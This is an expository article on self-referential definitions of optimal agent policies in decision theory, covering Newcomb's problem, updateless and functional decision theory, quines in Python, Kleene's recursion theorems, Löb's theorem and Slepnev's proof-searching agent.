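# Self-Referential Definitions of Optimal Policies and the Use of Quines

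## What is a policy, and how can its definition come to refer to itself?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. Most of the field treats the agent as a person facing some options. A smaller literature, which grew from about 2009 on the web forum LessWrong and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, treats the agent as a computer program and tries to state which program would choose best. Several of the resulting definitions refer to the very program they are meant to define. Researchers usually repair such definitions with a quine, a program that can obtain its own source code without receiving it as input.

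### An agent outside its world

Let the agent be a program A that takes an input x, containing everything the agent has observed so far, and returns an action A(x). The agent's policy is the function that A computes, which assigns an action to each input. The agent's source code is the text of the program. Many different texts can compute the same policy. For example, a program that looks up its actions in a table and a program that calculates them have the same policy if they always return the same action for the same input.

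Ranking policies also requires a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome, and a set of probabilities. The expected utility of a choice is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability under that choice.

Suppose A must pull one of two levers. The left lever pays $5. The right lever pays $12 if a hidden fair coin landed heads, and nothing if it landed tails. With dollars standing for utility, the right lever is worth $6 and the left $5, so A should pull the right lever. Now suppose A also receives an input from a sensor that reports how the coin landed and is correct three times in four. There are four possible policies, since A can pull either lever after either report. The right lever is worth $9 after a report of heads and $3 after a report of tails. The best policy is to pull right on "heads" and left on "tails", which earns $7 on average.

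That arithmetic does not refer to A. The levers give a known function from actions to chances of money, so a designer could find the best policy before writing any code. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of their own environment, illustrates this situation with Alexei, who plays a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pixels. Alexei is outside the game and can hold all of it in his head, so "choose the action with the highest expected utility" is a complete instruction for him. The survey's other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to improve, and her choice of action is itself a fact about that world. She has no function that takes her possible actions as inputs.

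### Newcomb's problem and the circular definition

A simple way to put an agent inside its world is to have someone in that world predict it. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick presented in 1969, the agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), such predictions have been right 99% of the time, so agents who take only the opaque box average $990,000 and agents who take both average $11,000.

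Philosophers disagree about what to do here. Causal decision theorists, who judge an act by what it brings about, point out that the boxes are already full or empty. If p is the probability that the million is there, one box is worth $1,000,000 × p and two boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. This calculation is not circular, because it treats the prediction as something the choice cannot affect, like the coin behind the lever. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the predictor reached her prediction by modelling the agent's own decision procedure. On their view, the agent and the predictor's model of it must give the same answer, just as two working calculators must give the same answer to the same sum. Defenders of two-boxing usually say that the problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what the agent will decide, not to how it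 reaches the decision. Anyone who agrees with them that the prediction should vary with the choice has to say what would happen if the very program making the choice returned something else.

To make that concrete, let the predictor be perfect and let her work by running A:

```
world():
    prediction = A("two boxes")
    opaque     = 1,000,000 if prediction is "one", otherwise 0
    action     = A("two boxes")
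    return opaque if action is "one", otherwise opaque + 1,000
```

The world now calls the agent twice. If A computes the policy "take one box", the world returns 1,000,000, and if A computes "take both", it returns 1,000. No run of the world returns 1,001,000. A definition of the best agent that respects this looks as follows:

```
A(x) = f*(x)
where f* is the function f that maximises  E[U given that A computes f]
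```

Here E stands for expected value. A appears on the left as the program the definition is meant to specify, and again on the right in the condition under which policies are compared. In the lever example, the right-hand side contained only levers and a coin. Removing A from the right-hand side here would break the link between prediction and action and bring back the causal theorist's p. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, in *Identity and quining in UDT*, treats a definition of this kind as the usual form of updateless decision theory and remarks that A gets into its own definition by quining.

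Replacing the question "what if my decision function had another output?" with "what if I used another decision function?" does not remove the difficulty in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an agent whose decision function d goes through a list of other functions, not including d itself, works out how well the agent would do with each, and imitates the best. Because the predictor predicts d, the agent must imagine a world in which everyone who predicts d predicts as if d behaved like the function being tested, which is the original question with d in place of A.

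An equation can have its unknown on both sides and still make sense. For example, x = 6 − x has one solution, x = x + 1 has none, and every number solves x = x. The definition of A could likewise have one solution, none, or many. We need to know which, and whether a program that satisfies the definition would ever finish running.

The condition "A computes f" is also peculiar. A is a deterministic program, so mathematics already settles which function it computes, and the condition is false for every other f. An expectation under that condition makes sense only for someone who does not yet know which function A computes. Uncertainty about facts that mathematics has already fixed is called logical uncertainty. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, illustrates it with two calculators, both set to compute 123 × 456, one bound for Mars and one for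 Venus. An observer can inspect every part of both machines before launch and still be unsure what either screen will show, because the observer has not done the multiplication. When the Venus screen shows 56,088, the observer learns the arithmetical fact that was missing, and so knows what the Mars screen shows. An agent can be similarly uncertain about itself. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) note in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that someone who has a program's full text and knows every rule of logic may still be unable to say what the program will return. They added that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning yet existed, and the definition of A depends on one.

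### How early authors wrote the program into its own definition

Yudkowsky's 2009 post has the self-reference in plain English. The agent should take the action a that maximises the following sum over outcomes o:

```
Σ  Utility(o) × P(this computation yields a  □→  o | rest of universe)
```

The boxed arrow means "if this were so, that would be so", and "this computation" refers to the computation evaluating the formula. Yudkowsky labels the formula "Godelian diagonal", after the logician Kurt Gödel's method of building sentences about themselves, but does not spell out the construction. He is more worried about what happens once the formula can refer to itself, because of a puzzle that the computer scientist Gary Drescher had put to him. In the puzzle, actions are numbered from 1 up, and each is worth its own number. The agent looks at action 7 and values it at 7, then looks at action 6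 and reasons: "Suppose I choose 6. I am a utility maximiser, and I know of an option worth 7. So if I choose 6, it must be worth at least 7." The inference is sound, but its conclusion is false because action 6 is worth 6.

Yudkowsky answers with a technique from the theory of causal graphs developed by Judea Pearl and others. To suppose that a variable had a different value, one sets the value by hand and deletes the equation that normally produces it. The consequences of the new value still follow, but one may not infer its causes from it. When the variable is the output of the agent's own calculation, this blocks the step from "I choose 6" to "6 must have come out best". The predictor's act is still a consequence of the output, so the agent still takes one box. Yudkowsky suggests that the technique may also be needed to stop an infinite regress in which the formula models its own output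 in order to decide that output.

The same summer the cryptographer Wei Dai put the matter from the program's side. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, invites the reader to be a decision algorithm. You have your own source code S and a string X that records all your memories and sensory data, and you must return a string Y. How should you pick it? "Run S" is no answer, Dai observes, because the whole question is what S should be. His proposal is to look at what follows, as a matter of computation, from S returning one string instead of another on input X. Any program that calls S on X will receive that string, and any program that calls some other routine logically equivalent to S will feel the effect as well. Dai therefore describes the world as a program, or as a list of programs if the agent is unsure which world it is in, with S somewhere inside. Write E1, E2 and so on for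 the ways in which these world programs could run. Then S returns the string Y that maximises

```
Σ  P_Y(E1, E2, …) × U(E1, E2, …)
```

where P_Y is a probability distribution over how the programs would run if S returned Y on X. A "mathematical intuition" subroutine supplies P_Y. It is a placeholder for the missing theory of logical uncertainty, as Dai makes plain. The letter S does the work of Yudkowsky's "this computation": Dai meant it to stand for the agent's actual source code, which the agent would know through a trick of the quining type.

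His first example shows why the theory came to be called updateless. An agent has $100. Someone flips a fair coin and, on heads, asks for the $100. On tails, the agent receives $10,000 if a predictor finds that it would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and then cares only about worlds where the coin landed heads keeps its money. Dai's algorithm still counts both outcomes. With a perfect predictor, paying on heads leaves the agent with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way.

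The 2009 algorithm chooses an answer for one input at a time, and in early 2010 Dai found that this was a mistake. He had assumed that the logical link between copies of S would be enough to coordinate their answers on different inputs. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, describes a game in which this can fail. Someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but also simulates what the agent would have said had the coin landed the other way. If the two answers differ, the agent gets nothing. Suppose the agent sees heads, thinks it would probably say "$10" on tails, and believes its answer on heads has no bearing on that. Then "$10" is the better answer on heads, and the same reasoning with heads and tails swapped gives "$10" on tails. Dai revised the algorithm so that the agent ranks whole policies without considering its input, chooses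 the best, and only then looks up what that policy prescribes for the input. Two of the four policies in the coin game pay nothing, "always $10" pays $10 and "always $20" pays $20, so the revised agent takes the $20. Both methods give the same result in the lever example, because what happened after one report never depended on what A would have done after the other.

The revised version appears in the displayed definition of A. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), the best agent is the one whose policy has the highest expected utility under its prior, the beliefs it held before it observed anything.

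Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017 as a successor to these ideas, has the most openly self-referential formula of them all. An agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output of that function would have the best results. Yudkowsky and Soares write this as

```
FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises  E[V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a)]
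```

P is the agent's probability distribution, x its observations and V the value of the outcome. G is a graph of what depends on what, with arrows for both logical dependence and physical causes. The operator "do" is Pearl's surgery. The name FDT occurs on both sides, but the inner occurrence, here in quotation marks, is only the label of a variable in the agent's model. (The original underlines it instead, and the two authors say that their preferred version maximizes over policies.) They call the self-reference harmless because an agent can have a variable that stands for the value of FDT(P, G, x) without knowing that value, and because Kleene's second recursion theorem (1938) shows how to construct data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves. Soares had already given much the same answer with Benja Fallenstein. They describe a procedure, UDT, that takes the text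 of an environment and the text of an agent and identifies the agent's best policy. They then let the agent A be the program that runs UDT on its own text, concede in a footnote that this may seem circular, and refer the reader to quining.

In all of these, the program must access itself while it runs, but a definition that Kosoy proposed in 2013 works differently. She wanted a measure of intelligence. The existing one, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, scores an agent by its expected reward across computable environments and always places the agent outside the environment. Kosoy instead took Q to be the contents of some part of the universe at a given time, such as the program in a robot's memory. Her definition uses an estimator that knows the underlying physics, has computing time T, and tries to predict how much utility the universe will yield. It measures how much the estimate rises when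 the estimator is also told that the memory holds Q. The estimate hardly rises if T is very large, because the estimator can deduce Q from the physics, or if T is very small, because it has no time to use the information. Kosoy set T to the intermediate value where the gain is greatest, so that the estimator cannot foresee Q but can work out what Q would lead to. Q then counts as maximally intelligent if it is the best thing to have in that memory, given that the universe is of a kind that gives rise to Q.

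So Q appears twice, as a candidate and as part of the evidence used to judge the candidates. The self-reference is in the test, which somebody who already has Q applies from outside, so Q itself need not contain or find its own text. Several programs could pass such a test, each the best choice for the kind of universe that produces it, or none could pass.

### Reference, evaluation and consistency

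People who call such definitions circular may have any of three complaints in mind, and it pays to keep them apart.

The reference problem arises because the definition must mention a program that it is still defining. Say a programmer wants A to consist of a single instruction: find the best policy for the program whose text is "…", where the text of A goes between the quotation marks. The instruction is a little over 50 characters long before she pastes anything in. Once she pastes in those characters, it is more than 100 long, so the quoted text is no longer the text of the program. Pasting in the longer version makes the program longer again.

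The evaluation problem is that A seems to need its output in order to compute its output. Suppose A has its complete source code and tackles Newcomb's problem in the obvious way, by running the world program. The first line of that program runs A, which runs the program again, and so on, so A never reaches a decision. Knowing the answer in advance does not help either. *Embedded Agency* discusses an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If the agent has worked out that it will take the $5, then the probability that it takes the $10 is zero, and computing the expected utility of the $10 by ordinary conditional probability means dividing by zero. Later proposals have the agent search for proofs about its own action instead of running itself, but this creates other problems.

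The consistency problem is that an agent's belief about what it will do must match what it does given that belief. Suppose someone who can read the agent's beliefs hides a prize behind whichever of two doors the agent thinks it is less likely to open. If the agent is confident that it will open the left door, it has every reason to open the right one, and vice versa, so no confident belief about its own choice can be correct. In other cases, conflicting beliefs can each make themselves true, whatever the payoffs. Yudkowsky and Soares describe Eve, who faces Newcomb's problem and follows evidential decision theory, on which one chooses the act that would be the best news about the world. If Eve starts out certain that she will take one box, taking two has probability zero, so she does not consider it and takes one. If she starts out certain that she will take two, she takes two for the same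 reason.

Solving one of these problems need not solve the others. The program that runs the world forever has an accurate copy of its own source code but never returns an action. In the door game, the payoffs are trivial to compute once the belief is in place, but no confident belief holds up. Eve consults no source code, and her beliefs about herself are faultless even when they cost her most of a million dollars. The word "harmless" in the 2017 paper is therefore correct about reference, which Kleene's theorem handles. For evaluation, it depends on the graph G, which has to show how the rest of the world would change if the function returned something else. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody yet knows how to construct such a graph from observation and experiment, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem in their theory.

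## How can a program contain its own source code?

A program can obtain its full source code by holding a shorter text and instructions that expand that text into the full source when the program runs. Pasting the text of A into A fails because no text can hold a complete copy of itself and anything more.

The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine found an English sentence that works like this:

> "Yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation.

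Quine's sentence '"Yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation' refers to itself without any word that means "this sentence". Putting the seven-word phrase after its own quotation produces the sentence itself. (The sentence is also a paradox, since it is true if and only if it is false, but what follows doesn't depend on that.) Douglas Hofstadter later named the technique after Quine. Tychonievich (2012) describes quining as a way to get self-reference in a language that has no notion of "self" or "this".

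### A quine in Python

Here is a complete program in the language Python that prints its own source code:

```
t = 't = %r\nprint(t %% t)'
print(t % t)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program as a string named t. The template has a gap, written %r, where the template itself belongs. In Python, t % z fills the gap in t with z, and the r means that z is inserted in quotation marks, with each line break written as \n. Because a single percent sign would mark a gap, the template has %% wherever the finished program should have %.

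The program is short enough to run by hand. After the first line, t holds this text:

```
t = %r
print(t %% t)
```

The second line of the program computes t % t, which fills the gap in the template with the template itself. Python copies "t = ", then inserts the template in quotation marks, with the line break turned back into \n. This reproduces the first line of the program. Python then starts a new line, copies "print(t ", turns %% into % and copies the rest. This reproduces the second line, so the output matches the program character for character.

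The template avoids an infinite regress by having a gap where a copy of itself would otherwise go. The program uses the template twice, as the pattern and as the text that fills the gap.

Printing the result is optional. The next program stores its text under the name src and then does something else with it:

```
t = 't = %r\nsrc = t %% t\nprint(len(src))'
src = t % t
print(len(src))
```

The first two lines store the text of all three lines in src, and the third prints the program's length, which is 71 characters including the two line breaks. The third line could apply any other function of a text instead of len. Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, describes a program that compares its input with its own text and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. A programmer who wanted A to find the best policy for A could write find_best_policy(src), but would also need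 an implementation of find_best_policy.

src holds the program's text only because the author made the template match the lines below it. If someone adds a comment at the end of the third line without changing the template, the program becomes longer than 71 characters but still prints 71. The program never checks whether src matches the code that is actually running.

### Kleene's second recursion theorem

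The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program in any reasonable programming language can contain its own source code and use it in any computable way, so the technique does not depend on Python's rules about quotation marks.

The notation [p](y) means the result of running the program with text p on input y. If the program never halts on y, [p](y) has no value. Two such expressions are equal if they have the same value or if neither has a value. A function is computable if some program computes it, and a computable function may be undefined for some inputs.

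The proof needs one tool, a function s that fixes a program's first argument. Given the text p of a program with two inputs and a value x for the first, s(p, x) is the text of a program with one input such that

```
[s(p, x)](y) = [p](x, y)
```

Kleene showed that such an s exists and always halts, a result known as the s-m-n theorem. The program s only has to edit the text of p. In Jones's version, s deletes the instruction that reads p's first input and adds one that sets the same variable to x, written as a quoted constant.

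The second recursion theorem states that for every computable function g(x, y) there is a program e such that, for every input y,

```
[e](y) = g(e, y)
```

In other words, g can be any recipe that takes a program text x and an input y, and some program carries out that recipe on its own text. To prove it, let v be the text of the program that takes (x, y) to g(s(x, x), y). There is such a program because g and s are both computable. Now let e = s(v, v). Then

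```
[e](y) = [s(v, v)](y)      because e is s(v, v)
       = [v](v, y)         by the property of s
       = g(s(v, v), y)     by the definition of v
       = g(e, y)           because e is s(v, v)
```

That is the whole proof. The text v corresponds to the template in the Python program, and s(v, v) corresponds to t % t.

Kleene devoted two lines to the theorem in a short note about names for infinite ordinal numbers. In *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, Moschovakis (2010) calls the proof "too short and tricky". He reports that when students asked Kleene how he had found it, Kleene said he had just fiddled around with the property of s. Logicians have since used the theorem so often that they tend to invoke it in passing. Moschovakis quotes Robert Solovay, who defined a function h using a program for h and added, "The apparent circularity is handled, using the recursion theorem,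 in the usual way."

Decision theorists use it in the same offhand spirit, so it is worth writing out what the theorem does for the definition of A. Let g be the function

```
g(x, y) = f*(y)
where f* is the function f that maximises
      E[U given that the program with text x computes f]
```

The definition of g is not circular, because x can be any program text. If g is computable, the theorem supplies a program A with A(y) = g(A, y), so A returns what the best policy for A prescribes. This solves the reference problem. But the theorem applies only if g is computable, and computing g requires a program that can take any text x and judge what would follow if x computed one function or another. The theorem does not provide such a program, which was supposed to come from the missing theory of logical uncertainty.

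The proof also never runs e. Jones points out that it does not use an interpreter, a program that can run other programs from their texts, although many applications of the theorem need one. He carries out the construction in a language with no loops or tests, in which every program halts after a fixed number of steps. A program therefore needs only very simple operations to obtain its own text, and running that text is a separate operation.

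Hartley Rogers popularised the theorem in a slightly different form. For any computable procedure h that turns program texts into program texts, some program e computes the same function as h(e). This follows from Kleene's version by choosing g(x, y) = [h(x)](y), so that e applies h to its own text and runs the result. Although the texts e and h(e) may be quite different, h leaves e's policy unchanged, so that policy is a fixed point.

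Rogers's version holds even for edits that seem to change every program's behavior. For example, let h be the procedure that edits a program so that it adds 1 to every output. A program that never produces an output behaves the same after this edit.

### Equations with no answer, and equations with too many

Suppose A takes no input and must return 0 or 1, and its designer requires that

```
A() = 1 - A()
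```

Let g(x) = 1 − [x](). By the second recursion theorem, there is a program p that satisfies [p]() = g(p), which means its output must equal 1 minus its own output. This is like having to open the door that a perfect predictor does not expect. The program computes its own source code, runs it, and subtracts the result from 1. That run does the same, as does the run inside it, so the program never halts.

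No program can satisfy the equation and return a number. If one returned a number a, then a would equal 1 − a, so a would be one half, which is not a permitted output. A program that never halts can satisfy the equation, because then neither side has a value. The theorem holds without exception because it counts such programs as solutions, so even A() = A() + 1 has one.

A program that tries to run itself faces much the same problem as one that tries to paste in its own source code. A run that halts cannot contain a complete step-by-step replay of itself plus one more subtraction, because the run would then take longer than itself. A program can avoid the problem for text by storing a template and expanding it, but nobody has a comparable trick for shortening runs in general. An agent that consults its own output and halts must therefore learn that output in some way other than replaying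 itself.

Now suppose the designer requires only that

```
A() = A()
```

Every program satisfies this equation, including the one that returns 0, the one that returns 1 and the ones that never halt. With g(x) = [x](), Kleene's construction and an ordinary interpreter give a program that runs itself forever, but the equation gives no reason to prefer that program to the others. So the equation doesn't specify what an agent should do, even though the theorem applies to it.

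The theorem guarantees that a program exists, but not that it produces an output or that it is the only solution. Whether a self-referential definition of a policy has a useful solution has to be proved separately for each definition. Having more than one solution can be expensive, as Eve's case in Newcomb's problem shows.

### Kleene's first recursion theorem

Another of Kleene's theorems about recursive definitions, published in 1952, does single out one solution. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (Kavvos, 2017) describes it as a theorem about extensional recursion, in which a definition may use only the values of the function it defines. The second recursion theorem allows intensional recursion, in which a definition may also use the function's source code.

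The usual way to define the factorial function is extensional. The factorial of 0 is 1, and the factorial of any larger n is n times the factorial of n − 1. One can read this as an operator F that takes a function f and returns another:

```
F(f)(0) = 1
F(f)(n) = n × f(n - 1)     for n > 0
```

The factorial function is a fixed point of F. We can build it from f0, the function that has no values. F(f0) has a value only at 0, because every other value would require one from f0. Applying F again gives a function with values at 0 and 1, then at 0, 1 and 2, and so on. The factorial function is the union of these approximations.

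The first recursion theorem states that this works for every operator F that meets three conditions. Each value of F(f) must depend on only finitely many values of f, adding values to f must never change or remove a value that F(f) already has, and some program must compute F on finite functions. Such an F has a least fixed point, which is computable. "Least" means that it has only the values that all fixed points share. The least solution of A() = A() is the function with no value, since the solutions 0 and 1 have nothing in common. A() = 1 − A() has the same least solution. The theorem therefore determines which solution to take, but in these two cases the solution is no use to an agent that must pull a lever, because it has no value.

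An operator like F gives the same result for any two programs with the same policy. Such an operator is enough if the rest of the world interacts with A only by calling it, as when the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs A. An agent that looks for proofs about its own program, or for places in the world where that program is running, needs the program's text and therefore the second theorem.

The second theorem does not always give the least solution. Kavvos (2016), in *Kleene's Two Kinds of Recursion*, retells a counterexample by Rogers. (Kavvos withdrew this preprint because of slight errors and put a corrected version in the 2017 thesis, but the counterexample is easy to check.) The second theorem comes with a recipe that turns any procedure h for transforming programs into a program n(h) that computes the same function before and after h transforms it. Rogers defines a procedure m that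 returns every program unchanged except n(m), which it replaces with a program Z that outputs 0 on every input. The definition of m refers to m itself, which the second theorem permits.

The transformation m changes no program's behaviour, not even that of n(m), which it maps to Z. Since n(m) is a fixed point of m, it computes the same function as m(n(m)), which is Z, so n(m) already output 0 on every input. As an operator on functions, m therefore leaves every function unchanged, so every function is a fixed point of it, just as every program solves A() = A(). The least fixed point is the function that is undefined on every input, but the recipe produces the constant function 0.

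The solution obtained by quining can thus depend on how a procedure is written, not only on what it does to functions. In some decision problems, the choice of quine matters. Moschovakis proves a theorem that covers both of Kleene's recursion theorems: if a definition may use both a program's text and the values of the function it computes, some program satisfies the definition, and its function is the least one that fits that program's text. So taking the least solution does not remove the dependence on the text.

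### The diagonal lemma and Löb's theorem

If an agent cannot learn its output by running itself, it might try to prove what its output is. Sentences can refer to themselves by the same construction that programs use.

Peano arithmetic, or PA for short, is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Gödel assigned a number to every formula of arithmetic, so that a statement about formulas becomes a statement about their numbers. Take any formula θ(v) with one variable v, such as "the sentence with number v has a proof in PA". The diagonal lemma states that there is a sentence σ for which PA proves

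```
σ  ↔  θ(the number of σ)
```

The double arrow means "if and only if". To build σ, let d be the function that takes the number n of a formula F(v) and returns the number of the sentence F(n), obtained by replacing v with n. This function is the counterpart of s(x, x) in the language of arithmetic. Now let F(v) be the formula θ(d(v)), let n be its number, and let σ be F(n). Then σ is the sentence θ(d(n)), and d(n) is the number of σ itself. Calculating d(n) is routine, and PA can verify the calculation.

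The lemma yields Gödel's sentence when θ is "v has no proof in PA". This sentence is true if and only if PA does not prove it. Moschovakis derives a version of the lemma directly from the second recursion theorem. In his version, PA proves σ exactly when it proves θ(the number of σ). This is a little weaker than PA proving the equivalence, but it is enough for Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The proof below uses the stronger form.

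The notation □C stands for the sentence of arithmetic that C has a proof in PA. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □C → C, then PA proves C. So PA proves □C → C only for sentences C that it also proves. One might expect it to prove the implication for every sentence C, since □C → C only means that C is true if PA proves it.

The argument needs three facts about provability, all of which Moschovakis lists among the rules and axioms of provability logic:

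- If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
- PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- PA proves □φ → □□φ.

Suppose that PA proves □C → C. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence σ that is equivalent to "if σ has a proof, then C". PA can now reason as follows:

```
1.  σ ↔ (□σ → C)        diagonal lemma
2.  □σ → □(□σ → C)      from 1, by the first two facts
3.  □σ → (□□σ → □C)     from 2, by the second fact
4.  □σ → □□σ            third fact
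5.  □σ → □C             from 3 and 4
6.  □σ → C              from 5 and the assumption □C → C
7.  σ                   from 6 and 1
8.  □σ                  from 7, by the first fact
9.  C                   from 6 and 8
```

Taking C to be the falsehood "0 = 1" gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove that 0 = 1.

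Let A be a program that uses a quine to obtain its own source code, searches through all the proofs of PA for a proof that A() = 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. PA can verify that if such a proof exists, the search will reach it and A will return 1, so PA proves □(A() = 1) → A() = 1. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A() = 1, so A finds the proof and returns 1. If A instead simulated itself and returned the result, it would satisfy only the empty equation A() = A() and never halt. But Löb's theorem also allows spurious proofs about actions that an agent will not take.

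*On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* makes the resemblance between Löb's theorem and the second recursion theorem exact by reading □C as "source code for an object of type C". Under this reading, a procedure that turns source code for an object of type C into an object of type C yields an object of type C by the second recursion theorem, just as a proof that □C implies C yields a proof of C by Löb's theorem.

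Self-reference is much easier for programs than for proofs because a programming language can have an interpreter. An interpreter turns code into what it encodes, whatever the type, so it corresponds to having □C → C for every C. A programming language can have one because some of its programs run forever. If PA had □C → C for every C, Löb's theorem would let it prove every sentence, including false ones.

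### What the text does not reveal, and what it costs

A program's text determines its policy, but Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what a general method can determine from the text. If some computable functions have a property and others lack it, no program can take an arbitrary program text, always halt, and correctly report whether the function which that text computes has the property. One such property is returning "one box" in Newcomb's problem.

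The second recursion theorem gives a quick proof. Suppose D were such a program. Let a be a program whose function has the property, and b a program whose function lacks it. Let e be the program that obtains its own text and runs D on it. If D outputs yes, e then behaves like b, and if D outputs no, e behaves like a. Either way, D's output for e is wrong.

The theorem covers only properties of the policy. Properties of the text, such as its length, are easy to determine, as the 71-character program showed. The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it does not imply that an agent cannot know its own policy. It is easy to see what the program "return 1" computes, for example, and the program e in the proof is constructed only to make D fail. Tychonievich illustrates the limit with a "self-perfecting program" that generates random programs when idle and replaces itself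 with any that performs the same task faster. Quining gives the program its own text to compare with the others, but no general method can determine whether two texts compute the same function.

The construction takes little space or time. In the Python programs, the template repeats everything that comes after it, so a program with a long body roughly doubles in length when its author adds access to its own text. Jones finds the same doubling in Kleene's construction, where the finished program contains two copies of the original program's body and two of the routine that edits texts. A computer that stores repeated parts once needs space for only one copy of each. Because Jones's version has no loops, the program obtains its text in constant time.

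The slow part is running the text. In 1989 Jones and three colleagues implemented Kleene's theorem and used it to compute factorials. Their program had no recursion of its own. To get the factorial of n, it obtained its own text, used an interpreter to run that text on n − 1, and multiplied the result by n. The interpreted program then did the same with n − 2, so the interpreter had to interpret a copy of itself, and by the end there were n layers of interpretation. Suppose each layer makes a program ten times slower. The innermost run for the factorial of 6 is then a million times slower than normal. The running time grew exponentially with n, whereas an ordinary recursive program takes time proportional to n.

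Jones and his colleagues avoided this by changing the language. They added a constant whose value is always the text of the program currently running, and an instruction that passes a text to the interpreter already running instead of starting another one inside it. The interpreter already has the program's text, so neither addition adds much overhead, and the factorial program ran in linear time again. Jones still calls the extension "somewhat inelegant (even hacky)", and it means that every program must run under an interpreter, even if it never refers to itself.

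## How can an agent that knows its own code choose without first running itself?

An agent that has its own source code can prove theorems about what would follow from each of its possible outputs, and it can do this without running anything. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev worked out a simple version. In Slepnev (2010), *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, the agent A and the world are both deterministic programs, the world calls A, and A has the text of both. A takes no input, so its policy is a single action. Here is his version of Newcomb's problem, in which action 1 means taking only the opaque box and action 2 means taking both:

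```
world():
    box1 = 1,000
    box2 = 0 if A() = 2, otherwise 1,000,000
    return box1 + box2 if A() = 2, otherwise box2
```

The agent is a search through proofs:

```
A():
    for every proof in PA of length at most L:
        if it proves "A() = a → world() = u" for some a and u:
            record the pair (a, u)
    return the action recorded with the largest u
```

The sentences in quotation marks are about A, and A must be able to write them down to recognise a proof of one. A quine makes that possible. The program never calls A() or world(), so there is no regress, and the search always ends because L is fixed.

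In Newcomb's problem, the search soon finds two theorems. The first is that if A() = 2, the world program returns 1,000, because both of its calls to A return 2 and the opaque box is empty. The second is that if A() = 1, the world program returns 1,000,000. A therefore returns 1, the action with the larger payoff.

The theorem about action 2 has a false premise, because A returns 1. In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so "A() = 2 → world() = 1,000" is true, but so is "A() = 2 → world() = 7". Comparing such statements therefore seems a reckless way to choose between actions. Slepnev's defence is that A acts on the implication with the largest u, which makes its premise true. If PA proves only true sentences, the conclusion of that implication is then true as well.

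This shows that A chooses well if L is large enough for the search to reach the straightforward theorem about each action. The world returns the largest recorded u, which is at least as large as the u in every straightforward theorem. A silly theorem that assigns a low value to a good action does no harm, because A has also recorded the right value.

Nor can A rule out an action before it has chosen. Suppose the search found a proof that A() ≠ 2. Anything follows from a false premise, so a few more lines would prove that A() = 2 → world() = 1,000,000,000. A would then take both boxes, and PA would have proved something false. If PA is sound, then, no such proof turns up, except perhaps one so close to length L that the extra lines don't fit. (PA does prove A() ≠ 2 eventually. A run of A is a finite calculation, and PA can write it all out, but that proof is longer than L.)

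Several readers of Slepnev's post asked why A could not go through this argument itself and conclude that it will take one box. A can prove both implications, but to conclude "I will return 1", it would also have to prove that the search will not find a higher value for action 2. The search would find one if PA were inconsistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. The agent can therefore have its complete source code and still not know what it will do.

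Nobody could run this program on a real problem, because the number of proofs grows exponentially with L, and Slepnev calls it impractical. But the example does show, as he intended, that an agent can know its own code perfectly and still weigh alternatives.

### Controlling a program that has no inputs

An agent can solve Newcomb's problem as Slepnev wrote it more easily, without proofs or a quine. It could replace every call to A in the world's code with the number 1, run the result, do the same with the number 2, and pick whichever paid more. When a reader suggested this, Slepnev admitted that his algorithm does not add much in worlds where all the calls to A appear explicitly in the code.

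Vladimir Nesov, who developed these ideas alongside Slepnev, considered a world where they are not. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, gives the predictor a program of her own, here called B:

```
world2():
    box1 = 1,000
    box2 = 0 if B() = 2, otherwise 1,000,000
    return box1 + box2 if A() = 2, otherwise box2
```

B returns the same action as A, but its code may look nothing like A's. An agent that replaces only the visible call to A will treat box2 as a fixed quantity, as causal decision theorists do, and take both boxes. B then also returns 2, and the agent gets $1,000. A proof-searching agent does better if it can prove that A() = B(), because it can then derive the two implications from the original problem and take one box.

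A needs its own source code to state theorems about itself and to recognise other programs that give the same answer. The first use is almost a formality, because the proofs in the original world never examine the program named "A()" and would work for any program with that name. The second use depends on what the code contains. Proving that another program B gives the same answer is easy if B is a copy of A with the variables renamed. If B is very different, there may be no proof of reasonable length, and Rice's theorem rules out a method that always works.

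Having code to read can also hurt the agent. Suppose B is so simple that A can work out what B returns by tracing its steps. A then knows whether the million is there before it chooses, so it evaluates each action with B's answer held fixed. Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead, so A takes both. If B is accurate, it predicts this, and A gets only $1,000. Slepnev and Nesov knew of this problem but had no satisfactory answer.

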